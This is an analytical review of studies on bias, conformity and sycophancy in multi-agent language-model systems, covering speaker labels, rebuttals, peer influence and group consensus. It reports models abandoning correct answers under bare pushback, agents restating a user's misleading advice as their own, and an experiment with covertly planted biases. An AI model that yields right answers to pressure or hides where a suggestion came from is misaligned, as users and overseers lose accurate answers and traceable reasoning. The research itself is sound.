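Once all the agents agree on one word, nothing changes. That agreement lasts only if it survives a small deviation, in which a few agents have a different record. The equation gives a number, called an eigenvalue, that is positive if the deviation grows and negative if it dies out. For Llama, it is +0.255 for agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for agreement on "gay". The theory therefore predicts the reversal, since a large group cannot stay with "straight", the word its members prefer at first, but can stay with "gay".

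For many other pairs, both agreements are stable, and the one a group reaches depends on the path it takes from its start with empty records. The equation also accounts for groups that never agree. Large Llama groups did not settle on either "less" or "more", and for that pair both eigenvalues are positive, so neither agreement is stable.

However, the response function has to cover enough memory. Flint Ashery and colleagues' numbers for Llama 3.1 allow a rough check. After one meeting, an agent says M with a probability of 0.990 if both had said M, 0.951 if it had said Q and its partner M, 0.005 if it had said M and its partner Q, and 0.003 if both had said Q. Suppose that a researcher stops measuring there and applies these responses to all later meetings. If a share m of the agents says M, the next share is

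m′ = 0.990m² + 0.951m(1 − m) + 0.005m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)².

In the calculation, M starts at 50%, falls to 48.7%, 47.5% and 46.2%, and ends at about 6%. The calculation predicts that Q wins, but the live groups favoured M. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving the number of contacts out of Baumann and Starnini's cascades.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) presents a theory in which a group of debating agents moves to a biased consensus once its members' conformity exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on the randomness of their answers. The theory's predictions matched controlled experiments, and mixing different agents weakened the effect. To keep the mathematics manageable, the study limited every answer to two options and gave the agents only a short memory.

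Flint and colleagues also ran a version of the naming game in which agents added short justifications to their words. Groups again developed biases from neutral starts, and larger groups developed stronger ones, though the team has not yet established whether reversals occur. Because the justifications are free text, this version has no complete table of responses from which to build an equation, so the argument for running the group is much stronger here.

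### Static scores that change with the prompt's format

Tang, Truong and colleagues make the second argument, which is about the static tests themselves, in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They gave 11 openly available models two fairness tests. BBQ uses questions about people from different social groups to measure how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. Difference-Awareness checks whether a model recognises when it is right to treat groups differently.

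The researchers then changed only the layout of the prompt. They presented the answer options in 11 ways, including with letters, numbers or bullets, or not at all, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the resulting 22 formats five times.

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variance in the scores that the format accounts for. Calculated separately for each model and category of questions, it had a median of 54% for BBQ questions whose context settles the answer and 61% for those whose context leaves it open. The medians for the other test's two scores were 85% and 91%.

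Each of these percentages describes one model's scores on one set of questions, so the only source of variance besides the format is chance differences between repeated runs. If a model answers almost identically every time, even a tiny effect of the format produces an η² near 100%. With 22 formats and five runs each, η² would average 19% even if the format had no effect. The percentages are good evidence that the format has an effect, but not that the effect is large or that it exceeds the differences between models.

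BBQ scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 as the fairest. GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 on sexual orientation in one format and +0.005 in another. Tang and colleagues treat this as a change in the direction of the bias, though the second score is practically zero. Llama 3.3 70B's score on gender identity stayed between 0.100 and 0.113 in every format. On Difference-Awareness, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 0.020 to 0.830 in one category, depending on the format. In the four categories for which the researchers plotted rankings, many models moved from one end of the ranking to the other as the format changed.

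Someone who picks a model by its score in a single format could easily pick the wrong one, and would have little reason to expect the score to hold in a conversation, which has its own format. An experiment like Germani and Spitale's is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures the difference between two ratings given in the same format, although that difference may also depend on the format.

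### Was the conversational measure put to the same test?

Tang and colleagues propose measuring fairness from conversations instead. In their set-up, two copies of a model first answer a question separately. In each later round, both see the question again, along with the previous round's answers and reasons. One copy may have an assigned identity, such as a Black physician, while the other has none.

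The measure is the shift rate, the probability that an agent moves to its peer's previous answer when the two had disagreed. If o is the agent's answer, p its peer's answer and t the round, then

λ = P(o_t = p_(t−1) | o_(t−1) ≠ p_(t−1)).

If two agents disagree 200 times and the first switches to the second's answer in 50 of those cases, the first agent's shift rate is 25%. The effect of an assigned identity is the shift rate with it minus the shift rate without it.

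Tang and colleagues collected 8 million conversations from eight models, using questions from three fairness tests. In ten combinations of model and identity, the identity significantly changed the shift rate on all three tests, and each time it made the agent less likely to adopt its peer's answer. They take this agreement between tests as evidence of stable behavior that does not show up in static scores.

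But all 8 million conversations used the same format, without displayed options and with the reasons before the answer. Using three sets of questions is a good safeguard against a result that depends on particular questions. It doesn't test whether the result would hold in other formats, and the static scores did not hold when the format changed. Repeating a sample of the conversations in all 22 formats would settle whether this result does.

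The shift rate is also closer to a static measurement than it looks. The agents have no memory, see only the previous round, and are not told which of the two answers was their own, so each one just reads a question with two answers and gives an answer. A researcher could show the same text to a single model with the same identity and get the same probabilities. If both agents had identical instructions and chose only between the two answers, their shift rates would on average add up to 100%, because anything that leads one agent to keep its answer would lead the other to switch to it. The live conversation contributes only the disagreements that actually arise between such agents.

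### Agents that drift away from an assigned opinion

In another experiment, models showed a bias in conversation that questionnaires had missed. In *Unmasking Conversational Bias in AI Multiagent Systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2025) created small echo chambers by giving two copies of a model the same strong opinion on a divisive topic, such as abortion, gun control, healthcare or immigration, and telling them to defend it. The published version (2026) covers nine models and eight topics, with 50 conversations of 20 messages for each model, topic and political side. A separate model, Llama 3 70B, rated the stance of every message on a five-point scale.

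Two agents that agree give each other no reason to change their minds, so the researchers counted any move to the opposite side as bias. These moves were frequent, especially when both agents started as conservatives, and became more likely as the conversation went on. Standard political questionnaires did not detect the bias in most of the models.

The result is hard to interpret because, after each message that expressed an opinion, the software rewrote the agent's instructions to match the stance that the rating model had detected. One conciliatory sentence could therefore lead to a prompt that gave the agent a milder view. A rating error could do the same, and the rating model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.84 against human labels. Some of the drift may come from this rule rather than from the conversation. Repeating the experiment with fixed instructions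 would show how much.

The two tests may also measure different things. Political questionnaires usually test for a model's own views, whereas the echo chamber tests whether a model keeps to a role, which it could fail to do even when writing alone. The direction of the drift was unsurprising, since Coppolillo and colleagues connect it to the liberal leaning that earlier research had documented in many models. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) use a statistical method to separate the other agent's influence from three biases: a pull towards the model's default stance, a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and a pull towards the stance of the agent that spoke first.

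### When the whole exceeds the sum of its agents' biases

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* starts from the hypothesis that structured workflows amplify small random biases into large ones, whereas developers sometimes hope that several agents will dilute one another's biases. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted biases to test how they combine. Their system used records of 395 students to predict which of them would fail a mathematics course. One agent summarised the patterns in the data, and a second predicted each student's result. A conventional statistical model made its own prediction, and a judge agent decided whenever the two predictions differed.

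The researchers secretly instructed one, two or all three agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the effect as the fall in female students' predicted failure rate plus the rise in male students' rate, compared with a run without the instruction. With Gemini 3, the effect was 10.3 points when only the summarising agent received the instruction, 7.7 when only the predicting agent did, and 0.8 when only the judge did. These add up to 18.8 points, but the effect was 36.6 points when all three agents received the instruction.

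Wu and colleagues write that other models behaved similarly, which their own results do not bear out.

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect with all three agents instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 points | 36.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 points | 9.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 points | 8.3 points |

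Only two of the five models exceeded the sum, and GPT-5.4's excess is within the margin of error. In a second set of 649 students, Gemini 3's total was 14.0 points and the sum was 11.3, a difference that could also be due to chance. System-wide bias can therefore exceed the sum of its parts, but the only evidence comes from one model on one set of records, with biases that the researchers had planted.

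The system's structure offers a simple explanation. The judge decides only when the two predictions disagree. If only the judge is biased, it has few disagreements to decide. If only the predicting agent is biased, it creates disagreements, but the judge can rule against it. If both are biased, the predicting agent creates disagreements and the judge settles them in the same direction.

Suppose a borderline student passes only if both agents favour the student, and the instruction raises each agent's probability of doing so from 20% to 60%. The student passes 4% of the time if neither agent has the instruction, 12% if one does and 36% if both do. Instructing one agent adds 8 percentage points, but instructing both adds 32, twice the sum of the separate effects, even though each agent behaves as it did when tested alone. A developer could calculate this joint effect in advance by knowing how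 the system passes cases along and measuring each agent on the cases a biased agent would send it, but would miss the effect by testing each agent only among neutral ones.

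## Whether a speaker's message is judged like a bare statement

The two views differ first on whether a model judges a claim the same way when a speaker makes it as when it stands alone. If the verdict changes, researchers need to know by how much, in which direction and for which models.

### "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this speaker correct?"

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how a model judges a bare statement and a speaker's message. The questions covered facts, science, mathematics, medicine, social situations and personal advice, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. In the statement version, the model reads "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]" and decides whether it is correct. In the speaker version, Speaker 1 asks the question, Speaker 2 gives the same answer, and the model decides whether Speaker 2 is correct, without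 talking to either speaker.

Overall accuracy can hide a change between the two versions. A model that agrees more readily with speakers will do better when the speaker is right and worse when the speaker is wrong, and the two changes can cancel out. The researchers therefore defined a Dialogic Deference Score (DDS), where Acc is the share of correct verdicts:

DDS = [Acc(correct speaker) − Acc(true statement)] − [Acc(incorrect speaker) − Acc(false statement)].

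Suppose a model correctly judges 60% of true statements and 80% of false statements, but 75% of correct speakers and 65% of incorrect speakers. Its average accuracy is 70% in both versions, but its DDS is 15 − (−15) = +30. A positive score means the model agrees more with speakers than with statements, and a negative score means it agrees less.

The DDS is larger than the change in behavior it measures because it adds two changes together. In the example, the model says "yes" 15 points more often to correct answers and 15 points more often to incorrect ones, so the DDS is 30. Halving a DDS gives the average change in how often the model agrees.

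Across ten domains, more than 3,000 items and five models, the mean absolute DDS was 15.9 percentage points, while accuracy changed by less than two points. Adding a speaker therefore changed the rate of agreement by about eight points. The effect was two to five times as large on real conversations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

An average over domains can hide as much as accuracy does. In the January 2026 preprint, which covered four models, GPT-4o's overall DDS was near neutral at −1.1, but its score was −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on the Reddit conversations. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had overall scores of about +30. Rabbani and colleagues also found that changing the version altered at least one model's verdict on 49.4% of the items, but all four models' verdicts on only 1.9%.

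Some of these changes are plain errors. GPT-4o-mini accepted the statement that humans have 24 ribs, then rejected the same number from Speaker 2 while repeating that it was correct. Others may come from the wording. GPT-4o-mini rejected "Digging" as *the correct answer* to what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, because they also do research and analysis, but it accepted the same word from Speaker 2. Rabbani and colleagues class this as incoherent, but a careful person might respond the same way, since calling something the correct answer is a stricter claim than giving it in conversation. Adding a version with a question and an answer but no speaker would separate the effect of the speaker from that of the phrasing.

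*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025), an earlier and smaller experiment by part of the same team, also found changes in both directions. It used questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini agreed more often when judging speakers. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% on true statements to 75.1% on correct speakers and fell from 80.3% on false statements to 67.3% on incorrect speakers, a DDS of about +28. Llama 3.1 8B became more critical, with a DDS of about −8. Across the models, performance changed by an average of 9.24%.

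The researchers then told each model that its previous answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 5.9% when judging true statements and from 75.1% to 25.4% when judging correct speakers. Contradicting the model had a far larger effect than adding a speaker.

### The same counter-argument as a judge's option and as a rebuttal

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied contradiction more closely, with arguments that the model could assess on their merits. They tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025, as follows:

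1. Each model answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and wrote out its reasoning.
2. The researchers collected questions on which another model had given a different answer. In about half of these cases the tested model was right and the other wrong, and in the rest it was the reverse.
3. In the rebuttal version, the other model's full reasoning arrived as the user's next message, with a request to weigh it against the earlier analysis and choose a final answer.
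4. In the judge version, the tested model read the question, its original response and the other response in a single prompt and picked the more accurate response.

The counter-argument won 43.6% of the time in the judge version and 56.1% of the time as a rebuttal. The table gives the results for each model. The correction rate is the percentage of wrong answers the model gave up minus the percentage of right answers it gave up.

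| Model | Counter-argument wins, judge | Counter-argument wins, rebuttal | Correction rate, judge | Correction rate, rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.7% | 36.5% | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 36.2% | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.0% | 34.4% | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.1% | 74.6% | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 37.6% | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 86.0% | 26.3 | 11.3 |
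| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 65.1% | 29.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4% | 77.9% | 35.8 | 22.4 |

Seven of the eight models accepted the counter-argument more often when it was presented as a rebuttal, although the differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were not statistically significant. Most of the average effect comes from Meta's three Llama models, whose acceptance rose by 25 to 30 points. Acceptance by the other five rose by an average of four points.

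GPT-4o mini changed in the opposite direction, with a statistically significant drop of 8.5 points. In both experiments by Rabbani and her colleagues, the same model agreed more with speakers than with statements. Evidently a model can be lenient towards a speaker it is judging and still defend its own answer against a user, a difference that a single score for "agreeableness" would not capture.

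The experiment does not show which part of the rebuttal version matters: the first answer becoming the model's own earlier turn in a conversation, the challenge coming last, or the challenge coming from the user. In a debate between agents, the challenge comes from a peer, but the software usually pastes peers' answers into the prompt, where they may look much like a user's message.

### Why more persuasion is not more accuracy

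Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong. To measure the net benefit, Kim and Khashabi defined the correction rate:

correction rate = P(adopts the other answer | own answer wrong) − P(adopts the other answer | own answer right).

The share of wrong answers the model corrected exceeded the share of right answers it gave up by an average of 24.6 points in the judge version and 21.1 in the rebuttal version. Suppose the model starts 100 disagreements with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. As a judge, it corrects about 28 wrong answers and gives up about 16 right ones, ending with about 62 right. Facing a rebuttal, it corrects about 33 and gives up about 23, ending with about 61. The model changes its answer about 12 more times when it faces a rebuttal, but it ends up slightly less accurate because more of those extra changes abandon right answers than correct wrong ones.

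However, the whole drop in the average correction rate comes from two of the eight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The other six averaged 22.5 points as judges and 22.6 when facing a rebuttal. Most of these six changed their answers more often in conversation, but they were about as good at telling when to change them.

The wording of the challenge had a much larger effect than the setting. "The answer should be C", with no reasons, won 84.5% of the time and had a correction rate of only 17.1. When the researchers presented the same bare answer in a formal request for assessment, it won 24.1% of the time. This 60-point difference is almost five times the difference between judging and rebuttal. There are many wordings to test. A later study, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), distinguishes 21 ways for a user to phrase an opinion, which vary in confidence, claimed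 expertise, social pressure and stakes, among other things.

Fuller arguments still won more often. In the formal style, a full argument won 56.1% of the time, an argument with half its sentences missing won 43.3%, and the answer alone won 24.1%. Kim and Khashabi also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade both sides' arguments in 319 of the disagreements. On average, winning rebuttals were slightly better than the original answers, and losing ones were worse.

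To get a model to correct itself, they recommend opening a new session and asking it to evaluate both answers. Agent developers could likewise send a disputed point to a fresh copy of the model. Going by the figures above, this would help a lot with some models and hardly at all with others.

### Experts, friends and other models

Some of a message's influence doesn't depend on its speaker. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) keeps the asserted answer the same and changes who gives it. The simplest version is "The answer is X" with no speaker. Other versions attribute the answer to "Person 1", to named peers who talk informally, or to a panel of expert professors. Most of the conformity appears even without a speaker, so a model that moves towards a peer's answer may be reacting mainly to seeing an answer in its prompt.

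Expert labels do add to the effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models (Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and morals. The prompt added that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was correct in a random half of the cases, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

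The models gave a wrong answer to a reading question 36.5% of the time when nine experts agreed on it, and 16.0% of the time when nine other language models did. The gap was similar for reasoning questions (39.0% against 15.5%) and moral questions (63.9% against 38.7%). Without any advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so the nine experts added about 25 percentage points to the error rate and the nine language models added about five. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

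In a second experiment, the tested models received opposite answers from one person and one language model. They rarely changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question, but with a friend in only 28% to 40%. So the models did not generally favor human sources over AI sources.

The label experiment in *DialDefer* points to a different conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's DDS was 17.7 points higher when the speaker was called "User" than when the speaker was called "LLM". Names that suggested a gender or an ethnic background made a difference of about five points at most. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with humans as having worse consequences than disagreeing with AI, though the scores would look the same if the model treated people as more reliable. The "LLM" label lowered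 the score by 16.2 points, from 28.0 with neutral labels to 11.8, so GPT-4o-mini still agreed more with a speaker labelled as a language model than with a bare statement. The preprint is therefore wrong to describe the swing as one from deference to skepticism.

In Germani and Spitale's static experiment, by comparison, an AI label changed ratings by less than one point. The tasks differ too much for the three results to contradict one another. Germani and Spitale asked models to rate their agreement with statements that the models almost always endorsed, while Bajaj and Tiganj asked models to answer a question and gave them other people's answers as evidence. None of the three results can be treated as a general "AI label effect" that predicts how an agent will treat a message from another AI.

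Following an expert can also be reasonable. The experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts were right only half the time, but the models had no way of knowing this, and real experts are right more often. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) addresses this problem by stating the source's record in the prompt, for example that an independent source is correct a given percentage of the time. It also has a user and a professor endorse different answers. This design can show whether a model gives a source the weight its record deserves or is swayed by a title or the user's wishes.

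### Trust in a rating and trust in a bet

Even without conversation, the effect of a label can depend on how researchers measure it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families in mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

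Then the researchers showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. The expert was accurate 90% of the time and the algorithm 50% in half of the trials, and the accuracies were swapped in the other half. Most of the models now favoured the algorithm, often when it had the worse record. When the predictions were about students' performance, for example, they bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time, although it had the better record in only 50% of the trials.

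In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models (two versions each of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4). The average difference in trust ratings had almost disappeared, and in direct comparisons the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The bets had also become far more accurate. The probabilities below are for choosing the better predictor on a typical task, and come from putting the published regression coefficients into the logistic formula.

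| Models | Better predictor is the human | Better predictor is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | more than 99% |

The label could influence the older models more than a clear record of who was right, but it hardly affected the newer ones once they had seen the record. This matters for agents that work together for a while, because they can see how often a colleague has been right, whereas a static experiment on labels usually supplies only the label.

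### Persona labels between agents

Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, tested labels in exchanges between agents, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They gave agents personas (identities assigned in the instructions, such as "woman" or "Black"), and every agent could see the others' personas. In one task, agents with different answers to a graduate-level science question tried to agree on one. In the other, one agent tried to talk another out of its position on a political, ethical or social claim.

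All agents started from prewritten answers, so the researchers could swap the personas without changing the opening texts. They defined a persona's trustworthiness as the share of cases in which an agent without a persona switched to the position of an agent with that persona. They defined its insistence as the share of cases in which the agent with the persona kept its own position.

After one round, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 points on average, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. The White persona was the least trusted of the four racial personas with every model in both tasks. With GPT-4o, it persuaded the other agent on 66.4% of the disputed claims, while the other three each did so on at least 76.3%. Gender had a less consistent effect. With DeepSeek V3, "man" was the most trusted gender persona on science questions, but "woman" was the most trusted in the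 persuasion task.

This one-round test resembles a static experiment on source labels, except that the agent has already given an answer before it reads the labelled text. The results show that labels can still matter at that point, but not whether they matter as much as they would if the agent hadn't answered yet, because the study never has an agent judge the same labelled text before answering.

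The researchers also measured how accurately each persona answered the science questions alone. They found only small differences and concluded that the bias in the exchanges comes from the interaction. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied by 2.2 points between gender personas while its trustworthiness varied by 10.8. But accuracy varied more than trustworthiness for GPT-4o (5.0 points versus 1.3) and DeepSeek V3 (4.4 versus 2.6).

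The reader's own persona also matters. When Gemini 1.5 Pro agents argued over claims, they gave in 33.7% of the time on average across all pairs of racial personas, but 46.0% of the time when both agents had the same persona. A static experiment cannot detect this effect if the judge has no persona.

Li and colleagues also let some pairs argue for five rounds. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Black personas had by the end persuaded White ones nearly 10 points more often than White personas persuaded Black ones. With DeepSeek V3, the gap was 20 points in the first round and 24 in the fifth. These gaps reflect differences both in how well the personas persuade and in how firmly they resist persuasion.

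### The accuser or the accusation

Labels only roughly represent what agents learn about one another in conversation. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trust depends on a player's conduct in Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden "wolves" try to mislead the other players, the villagers. Language models played 200 seven-player games, and the researchers picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another.

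They then showed the recorded games to 40 openly available models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the place of a surviving player on the village side. Just before an accusation, it rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading the accusation, it reported how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3. Because the games were recorded, the model could not question the accuser.

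The model's suspicion of the accused depended on whether it had trusted the accuser and how strongly the accusation was worded. If it had trusted the accuser, its suspicion rose by about 0.95 points. If it had distrusted the accuser, its suspicion rose by 0.33 when the accuser was a villager and 0.14 when the accuser was a wolf. When the accuser was a villager, a direct accusation raised suspicion by 0.98 points and a cautious one by 0.49.

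Yang and colleagues criticize the models for accepting accusations from trusted players who are secretly wolves. But a player who trusts a wolf does not know that the accuser is one, so reacting equally to all trusted accusers is reasonable. The mistake was trusting the wolf earlier. The models' reaction to distrusted accusers is better evidence of poor judgement. If a probable wolf accuses someone, that person is more likely to be a villager, so suspicion of them should fall. It fell only in models with at least 30 billion parameters, and only slightly, by 0.12 points when the accuser was a wolf. These models also became more suspicious of the accuser, by 0.47 points, while the smallest models became *less* suspicious of an accuser they already distrusted.

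These differences depend on what the accuser had done earlier in the game, so a bare statement such as "player 4 is a wolf" could not have produced them. The researchers did not test the strongest closed models, so the results may not apply to those. The models also saw their own earlier ratings when they reported the change, which may have made the reported changes smaller.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and there are signs that source labels affect newer models somewhat less. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a view on a moral question and attributed it to the model's own earlier judgement, the user or another AI. The table shows how often the models adopted the view.

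| Model | Own earlier judgement | User | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The attribution made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Together with the January 2026 bets, this suggests that an effect measured on GPT-4o may not hold for current models. Newer models could still follow bad advice, even if they react to it similarly whoever gives it.

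*XYEval* (2026) tested how agents, including some running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, responded to misleading advice from a user during a task. The agents that succeeded had mostly disagreed with the advice, and most of the compliance occurred among agents that failed. The test did not present the same advice without a speaker, so it cannot show how much the user's authority contributed.

Agents sometimes restated the user's suggestion as their own, with phrases such as "My proposed fix", which static experiments on labels leave out. After that, the text the agent reads back no longer names the user as the source. This could considerably strengthen a bad suggestion's influence on a model like GPT-4o, which adopted a view five times as often when the view seemed to be its own as when it came from another AI.

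### Direction, size, ranking and group outcome

None of these studies measured the effect of the same label on the same text both with and without an exchange, so they cannot fully settle whether results carry over in any of the four senses. Kim and Khashabi come closest, because their models faced the same counter-arguments in both settings.

Some effects have the same direction in both settings. For example, all eight models tested gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones in both. The speaker's effect is much less consistent. Its direction changed with the subject for GPT-4o, with the task for DeepSeek V3's gender personas, and with the model's role for GPT-4o mini.

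The judge results predict the level of acceptance in conversation poorly, since acceptance rose by up to 30 points there and fell for one model. They predict the correction rate better, since it moved by less than four points in six of the eight models. A developer who knows only the judge results could make a fair guess at whether discussion will improve a model's accuracy, but would be badly wrong about Llama 3.3 70B.

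The strongest evidence that the judge version predicts the rebuttal version is the ranking of models by how easily they give in. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. For the correction rate, it is only about 0.5. Llama 4 Scout had the highest correction rate as a judge but came fourth when facing a rebuttal, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from a tie for third to last. Both correlations are rough because they are based on only eight models.

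No evidence yet supports predicting a group's outcome from verdicts on bare statements. Li and colleagues come closest, reporting one-round results and five-round outcomes for the same personas, but they did not calculate the five-round outcomes from the one-round results.

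## How much of a change of answer comes from the other agents

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' messages might have changed it anyway. Language models generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time, and an agent asked to reconsider may take the request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. To measure the peers' effect, researchers need a no-peer control, in which the agent answers again without seeing any other agent's message.

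Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often GPT-4o changes its answer without seeing answers from other agents. They asked it each of 198 graduate-level science questions three times in separate sessions, and two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. When they then showed the model one of its own answers, it changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

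### The same second round with and without peers

The main experiment went as follows:

1. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects.
2. The researchers kept the questions on which the five disagreed. With complete data for 1,040 questions, this gave 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question.
3. Each agent answered again in three separate sessions. In one, it saw only the question and its own earlier answer. In another, it also saw the four other agents' answers, and in the last it saw their reasoning as well. All three prompts asked it to reconsider.

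| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First round | – | 36.88% |
| No peers | 36.98% | 42.17% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% |

GPT-4o changed its answer 46.85% of the time after seeing its peers' answers, 9.87 points more often than in the no-peer control. That difference, rather than the full 46.85%, estimates the peers' effect, but it may be too low because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In 1,094 pairs, the agent kept its answer when alone and changed it after seeing its peers' answers, while in 581 pairs it did the reverse.

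Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone. In 960 of these pairs (29.30%), the agent switched to one of the others' answers after seeing them, which the researchers call strict conformity. In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to one of them when it could also read the reasoning.

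One session without peers is weak evidence that an agent is stable. If every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer each time, 37% of those that kept it once would change it the next time even without peers, and a rate of 29.30% would be no evidence of influence. The published counts rule out this extreme case, because agents that had changed their answer when alone changed it in 70% of cases after seeing the others' answers, compared with 33% for agents that had kept it. Some pairs are clearly more changeable than others, but chance probably still accounts for part of the 960 adoptions. A second session without peers for the stable agents would show how large that part is.

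### Corrections and new errors

A change of answer can correct an error, introduce one, or replace one wrong answer with another.

| Type of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's bare answer | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only with its reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When asked again with no peers, agents made 275 more corrections than new errors. Stable agents that adopted a bare answer made 54 more, and agents that switched only after reading the reasoning made 20 more new errors than corrections. Individual accuracy rose 9.0 points between the first round and the round with full reasoning, and 5.3 of those points came from simply asking again.

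The other 3.7 points amount to 192 right answers, and the published rates imply that stable agents contributed only about 65 of them. The rest came from agents that had also changed their answer when alone and chose better when they could see their peers' work. Strict conformity excludes these agents, so it isolates the peers' influence fairly well but misses most of the benefit of seeing the peers' work.

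Of the 1,811 stable agents that started out wrong, 891 had no peer whose right answer they could adopt. Whether the others switched depended heavily on how many of their four peers shared their answer. The table gives the rates for stable agents that saw full reasoning, and its last column covers only those with at least one peer who was right.

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right agents that adopt a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopt the right answer |
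|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 14.8% |

With equal support, agents usually moved more readily towards the right answer than away from it. The exception was an agent with no support. An agent that had the right answer but faced four wrong peers gave in 94 times out of 98.

### More right answers but the same vote

If the group decides by majority, extra right answers help only when they change the majority. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time in the first round. This rose to 77.35% after the second round, whether or not agents saw their peers' answers and reasoning. Compared with the round without peers, seeing this material turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong. The margin of error is about 0.6 points either way, so it could still have caused a small gain or loss. The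 round with peers also used 57% more tokens, the word fragments that developers pay for.

The rates in the last table may explain why individual accuracy rose without helping the vote. Suppose that on one question, three stable agents are right and two share a wrong answer. After they read each other's reasoning, the expected number of right agents rises from 3 to 3.7. On a second question, where two are right and three share a wrong answer, it rises only from 2 to 2.1. Individual accuracy across both questions rises from 50% to 58%, but nearly all of the gain is on the question where the majority was already right.

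Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a similar pattern with three small open models, each tested in groups of three copies. They compared three rounds of debate with three rounds in which each agent reconsidered alone. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended in full agreement, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases across the models. Debate beat a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, where the difference was not statistically significant. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, so someone who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after debate.

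### How the baseline changes the ranking of models

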